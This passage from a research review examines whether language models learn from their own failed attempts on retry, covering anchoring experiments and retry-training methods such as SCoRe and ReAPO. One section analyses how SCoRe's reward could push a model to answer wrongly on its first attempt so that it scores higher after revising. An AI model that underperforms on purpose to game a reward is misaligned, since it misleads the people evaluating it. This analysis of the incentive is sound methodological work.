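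An experimenter should sample plain retries at a temperature above zero and report how often they reproduce the failed attempt. For an agent that must use greedy decoding, a notice-only retry is the better baseline, because it changes the prompt without showing the failed attempt. A developer of such an agent would still want to know whether feedback beats plain retries at a higher temperature, since raising the temperature may be the easier fix.

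### How far the measurements extend

The constructed failures also make the size of the corrective gain a limited guide to real retries. A call that starts with a probability of 50% can become at most twice as likely, a rise of 0.7 nats. Models tend to make mistakes that already had a high probability, so the rise after a real failure will usually be much smaller than 17 nats, even if the model then repeats the mistake every time. The free runs avoid this problem, but they cover only one model and 24 tasks.

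All six models are also tiny by current standards. Within the SmolLM2 family, the effect weakened as the models grew, from 1.21 nats per token at 135 million parameters to 0.71 at 1.7 billion. The improvement came from a smaller text effect, so the larger models copied less but made no better use of the error message. A line fitted through all six models would reach zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan rejects this estimate because leaving out one model at a time moves it anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and all of these sizes are far beyond the range he measured.

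### Larger models and their own errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger models on a long but simple task. The prompt listed words with a number for each. At every turn the model received a word and added its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy with an error-free history comes from the length of the prompt, so any further loss as errors are added must come from the errors.

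Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that the models continued the prompt as someone who makes mistakes would. Copying one wrong answer cannot explain the drop, because each turn required a new total.

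Reasoning training removed the effect in this task. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have led the models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations, or that removing earlier reasoning from the prompt may have made each turn more independent. The models' written reasoning never referred to their earlier answers, so they avoided the errors by not using them, which resembles a plain retry more than learning from a failure.

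Non-thinking models also did better when given only their most recent turns. This works for a running total, where the last answer holds everything the model needs, but many tasks depend on older information.

#### Wrong answers to the same question

The turns in that experiment were steps of one task. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, came closer to a retry by asking the same question again after one or more wrong answers, without telling the model that they were wrong. One test used 50 programming problems that each model had failed on its first try, and showed the model a typical wrong solution of its own as its answer in five earlier turns. Accuracy fell by an average of 36% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with fresh attempts at the same problems. The fresh attempts are in effect plain retries, so this is direct evidence that strong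 models can do worse after seeing their own failures, at least when they aren't told the answers are wrong and the same failure appears five times.

Nam and colleagues also examined which mistakes seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters made on multiple-choice science questions. They inserted a randomly chosen wrong option as the model's earlier answer. Each question had three wrong options, so a third of the model's errors would match the inserted one by chance. After five turns with the same wrong answer, 65–94% of them did. Larger size did not reliably reduce this repetition, since the larger model repeated the inserted answer less often in two of the three families with two sizes but more often in the third.

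Correct answers in the prompt had a similar effect. When the prompt contained five copies of a correct program, all 50 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's samples were identical for three of five coding problems. This fits Gumaan's finding that the text in the prompt matters more than whether it is correct.

#### Reasoning models with a wrong draft

Cheng and colleagues tested eleven reasoning models with complete but wrong solutions in the prompt. They told the models to check each solution before solving the problem, and sampled 16 answers per problem. The table shows the average of their published scores on 60 problems from four sets of competition maths.

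| Model | Accuracy without a draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 62% | 49% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |

Reasoning training therefore does not always remove the effect. Qwen3 models lost nothing in the running-total task but about 15 points here. The most likely reason is that the wrong totals were bare numbers, which a model could ignore, while a draft is a full argument about the same problem, and the prompt asked the model to examine it. Among the open models, larger models clearly lost less only in the GPT-OSS family.

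Cheng and colleagues studied what the models took from the drafts using the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and measured the difference between two solutions by the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one, which shows that the models were anchored to the structure of the draft's reasoning as well as its wording.

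The models still lost a lot of accuracy on most benchmarks when they were told that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy it. Cheng and colleagues also looked separately at responses in which the model had itself correctly rejected the draft. In these, the Nemotron models recovered most of their accuracy and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. Selection may partly explain the recovery, because a model probably spots errors more often on problems that are easy for it.

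Another remedy resembled Gumaan's descriptions. The model first planned a strategy without the draft, then used the plan to keep only the draft's useful steps. On science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 17% to 44%, but leaving out the draft gave 47% with less computation. On one maths set, Nemotron-32B scored 92% with the filtered draft and 80% with none, which suggests that a failure can contain useful material. But filtering takes several extra calls to the model, and the comparison did not allow the same computation for the prompt without a draft.

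Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 3 points in this experiment, although it was among the models that did much worse in the tests by Nam and colleagues. Those tests showed it the same error five times, did not ask it to check the error, and limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

The small losses of the strongest models are encouraging but only weak evidence about retries, because the wrong drafts came from open models and the proprietary models solved most of the problems from a clean prompt. A retry follows a model's own failure, usually on a problem it finds hard, where it may be less able to recognise what went wrong.

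## Training models to use their failed attempts

If models tend to copy failed attempts in their prompts, training might teach them to use those attempts better. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Usually the model makes each attempt without seeing its earlier ones. To train on sequences of attempts, the software adds the first attempt to the prompt, has the model try again, and scores the second attempt too.

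Training on retries gives the model practice at revising, but also at the problems themselves, so it may do better on any attempt. A higher second-attempt score after training therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to use its failures. To show that, its informed retries must beat its own plain retries on the same failures. The FC-SWE experiments made this comparison, and informed retries did better only after training that included them. Most of the studies below did not test plain retries.

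### How SCoRe rewards a better second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe and applied it to two of Google's Gemini models, one for maths and one for short programs. After its first attempt, the model receives a prompt with a warning that there might be an error and a request to correct any error it finds. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the first answer was right, so the model revises right and wrong answers alike.

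Kumar and colleagues tried two simpler training methods, fine-tuning on examples of corrections and rewarding only the second attempt, and both failed. The models learned to write a good first answer and then barely change it. On the training problems, this strategy can earn as much reward as real correction.

SCoRe discourages it in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, while a penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model. Reward can then rise only through better second attempts. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

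bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *ReAPO*, give its value in the maths experiments as 10, which produces these totals before a small penalty for drifting from a reference model:

| First attempt | Second attempt | r₁ + r₂ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
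| Wrong | Right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy on 500 problems from MATH and on HumanEval. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

| Benchmark | Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Before | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
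| MATH | After | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval | Before | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval | After | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

Before training, accuracy on MATH fell 11.2 points from the first attempt to the second. After training, it rose 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers. Plain retries would have corrected about 30% if they succeeded half as often as first attempts, as in the BugsInPy experiments. Kumar and colleagues did not measure the plain-retry rate, which would have required sampling, because they used greedy decoding for these scores.

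The HumanEval result is better evidence of correction. The share of wrong programs that the model fixed rose from 17% to 32%, which accounts for most of the improvement, although plain retries might have fixed as many.

#### Sequential correction against parallel samples

The SCoRe experiments come closest to a resampling control in a comparison that allows each method 32 solutions per problem, sampled at temperature 0.7. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4%, while drawing 16 solutions and revising each one once raised it by 10.5%.

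This suggests that revision helped more than extra samples for a model trained to revise. The comparison does not isolate recovery from failure, because a vote also benefits when the model keeps its right answers. SCoRe also concentrates its bonus on second attempts, which puts a vote over first attempts at a disadvantage. A model trained only for single attempts reached 61.8% on its first try at MATH, against SCoRe's 60.0%, so independent samples from that model would have been a stronger baseline.

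### Training with a notice of failure

In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B on 8,000 maths questions, allowing one to five attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the model received its full earlier answer, a statement that the answer was wrong, a request to try alternatives and the number of attempts left. A correct answer earned the same reward on any attempt.

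Averaged over five maths benchmarks, accuracy rose from 45.6% with one attempt to 52.5% with two, so the second attempt recovered about 13% of failures. For a model trained on single attempts, accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 43.2%, a recovery of under 2% of failures.

Chung and colleagues did not run plain retries with either model. By the earlier recovery-rate formula, plain retries would match the 13% from the model trained on several attempts if ρ were 0.72, which is within the range that other experiments found. They would match the under 2% from the model trained on single attempts only if ρ were about 0.96. Unless decoding was greedy, the single-attempt model probably did worse after seeing its failure than it would have done on a fresh draw. Training on several attempts may thus have removed most of the harm from anchoring without making informed retries better than plain ones.

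In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their models even less information. The prompt contained the question, all the model's earlier wrong answers and a message such as "Try Again" after each. The reward shrank with every extra attempt, and a penalty discouraged repeated answers. After this training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 88.5% of a set of maths problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% for the same model trained on single attempts.

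Liu and colleagues describe the second figure as pass@5 from independent answers, but their results table labels every figure a five-turn success rate. Even if it is pass@5, the independent answers come from a different model, so the comparison doesn't show how often the model trained on several attempts would have succeeded with independent retries.

Another test replaced the feedback message with a blank one. Training and testing with the original message raised peak performance by more than 8%. This suggests the message helps somewhat, but retrying with a blank message is not independent resampling if the earlier answers stay in the prompt.

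Liu and colleagues also prove that the best strategy with access to earlier answers is at least as good as the best strategy without it, because a model can always ignore those answers. The proof concerns the best possible model, but the anchoring experiments show that real models often fail to ignore earlier answers.

### Retries as training material

Failed attempts can also help during training, even if the finished model never retries. Dao and colleagues tested this with ReAPO, a variant of GRPO. GRPO is a common training algorithm that draws a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. ReAPO gives each failed answer one informed retry and adds the retry to the group, so the model can learn from the problem if a retry succeeds. Each attempt gets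 its own score, so a successful retry does not reward the failed reasoning before it.

They then measured first attempts alone. Averaged over seven maths and science benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 31.0% after ReAPO and 28.8% after GRPO.

Extra independent answers might have taught the model as much as ReAPO's retries, which show it the failed answer. In a single training run with Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO with twice as many answers per problem matched ReAPO at 22.1%, though ReAPO generated about 20–30% fewer tokens. Doubling the group adds answers to every problem, while ReAPO adds them only after failures. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that this focus on harder problems probably explains part of the efficiency. A closer control would add one independent answer after each failure, without showing the model the failed one.

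Two other methods train on the feedback text itself. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) turns runtime errors and judges' comments into a training signal without a separate teacher model. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) is designed for problems where successes are too rare to learn from. The relevant control for such methods is training on feedback from the wrong task, as in İşcan's fine-tuning placebo.

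### A worse first attempt can look like progress

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems on its first attempt and 64 after revising. After training, it solves only 50 on its first attempt and still 64 after revising. The gain from revision has risen from 4 problems to 14, but only because the model does worse on its first attempt, and it solves no more problems in the end than before.

Plain retries by the trained model may not reveal this. If the model now always fails those ten problems when given only the original prompt, its plain retries fail too, and its informed retries solve ten more problems than its plain ones. The comparison also needs the original model's first-attempt and final scores, and preferably those of a model trained for single attempts.

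SCoRe's reward could encourage a model to get its first answer wrong, since a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 and two right answers earn 2. First-attempt scores still improved on MATH. On HumanEval, the number of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 88 to 86 of 164, while the number solved on the second rose from 93 to 106, so the lower first score explains little of the larger gain between attempts. The model that Chung and colleagues trained on several attempts had a higher average first-attempt score than their baseline, but it scored 2.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.6 points lower on OlympiadBench, another set of maths problems.

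Some training accepts this trade on purpose. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, maximise the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. With two attempts, that chance is

V = p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂

where p₁ is the success rate of the first attempt and p₂ that of the second after a failure. Raising p₁ slightly raises V by 1 − p₂ times as much. If retries already succeed 80% of the time, improving the first attempt is worth only a fifth of its usual value, and their method reduces its weight in training accordingly. According to Dao and colleagues, the method's advantage on MATH came mainly from better second attempts, while a simpler variant had better first attempts. This makes sense for a system that always checks its first answer. But it can also raise the recovery rate by leaving more easy problems among the failures.

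### Similar samples make plain retries a weak baseline

Training can also distort the comparison by making a model's answers more alike. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), two independent draws match with probability Σ q(y)². With three answers at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, they match 34% of the time. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, they match 81.5% of the time, so a plain retry adds little.

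Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.3 before training, so two independent attempts solve 51 of them on average. After training, it always solves 45 and always fails the other 55 from the original prompt, so plain retries recover nothing. If informed retries recover 6 of the 55, they look clearly better than plain retries, but the total is 51 again, so they have only made up for the variety that training removed.

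Dao and colleagues found a case of this narrowing. On GPQA, GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's first-attempt accuracy from 17.2% to 28.6% but lowered its pass@32 from 73.5% to 59.5%. After ReAPO, pass@32 was 69.5%, still below the untrained model's. GPQA is multiple-choice, so some of the untrained model's pass@32 may have come from varied guessing. GRPO raised pass@32 on five of the other six benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern in retries. The model they trained on single attempts gave the same answer every time on about 70% of the questions it failed five times in a row. They attribute this to narrower output distributions, although copying from the prompt could also contribute.

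Their GPQA results show why the comparison should include the untrained model. The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 62.5% of the questions within five attempts. After training on maths, it solved 56.9% if the training had included retries and 50.8% if it had not.

### Tasks that independent samples never solve

Both traps, and the difficulty of estimating plain-retry rates, would matter less on tasks that a model almost never solves by resampling. If 1,000 independent attempts at a task all fail, the model's success rate on it is probably below 0.3%, since at that rate at least one attempt would succeed 95% of the time. Suppose an experimenter collects 50 such tasks and gives the model ten informed retries on each. Even if every task had a success rate of 0.3%, ten plain retries on each would solve only one or two of the 50 on average. If the informed retries solved ten, luck would be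 very unlikely to explain the result.

A few failures are not enough to select such tasks. Each of İşcan's 290 cases had failed eight times, yet four more plain attempts at each passed the basic tests in 42 cases. The samples must also vary, so the temperature must be above zero. For a trained model, some samples should come from the untrained version. Fresh plain retries are still worth running, to catch tasks that failed 1,000 times by bad luck. The experiment also needs notice-only and placebo arms, and feedback that does not give away the solution.

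Dao and colleagues ran a similar test on the AIME 2025 maths problems, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base without further training. They compared independent attempts with pairs in which the second attempt followed a failed one and a notice that the answer was wrong. Independent attempts did slightly better when the budget of responses was small, but the pairs did better when it was large. The pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses. By that point the easier problems had already been solved, so the difference must come from problems that independent attempts rarely solve.

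The advantage may not come from better reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 2,048 random guesses would include the right answer 87% of the time. A retry that merely avoids the previous answer produces more varied guesses, which is enough to gain an advantage with this many attempts. Problems that require a proof or a working program would be much harder to solve by guessing.
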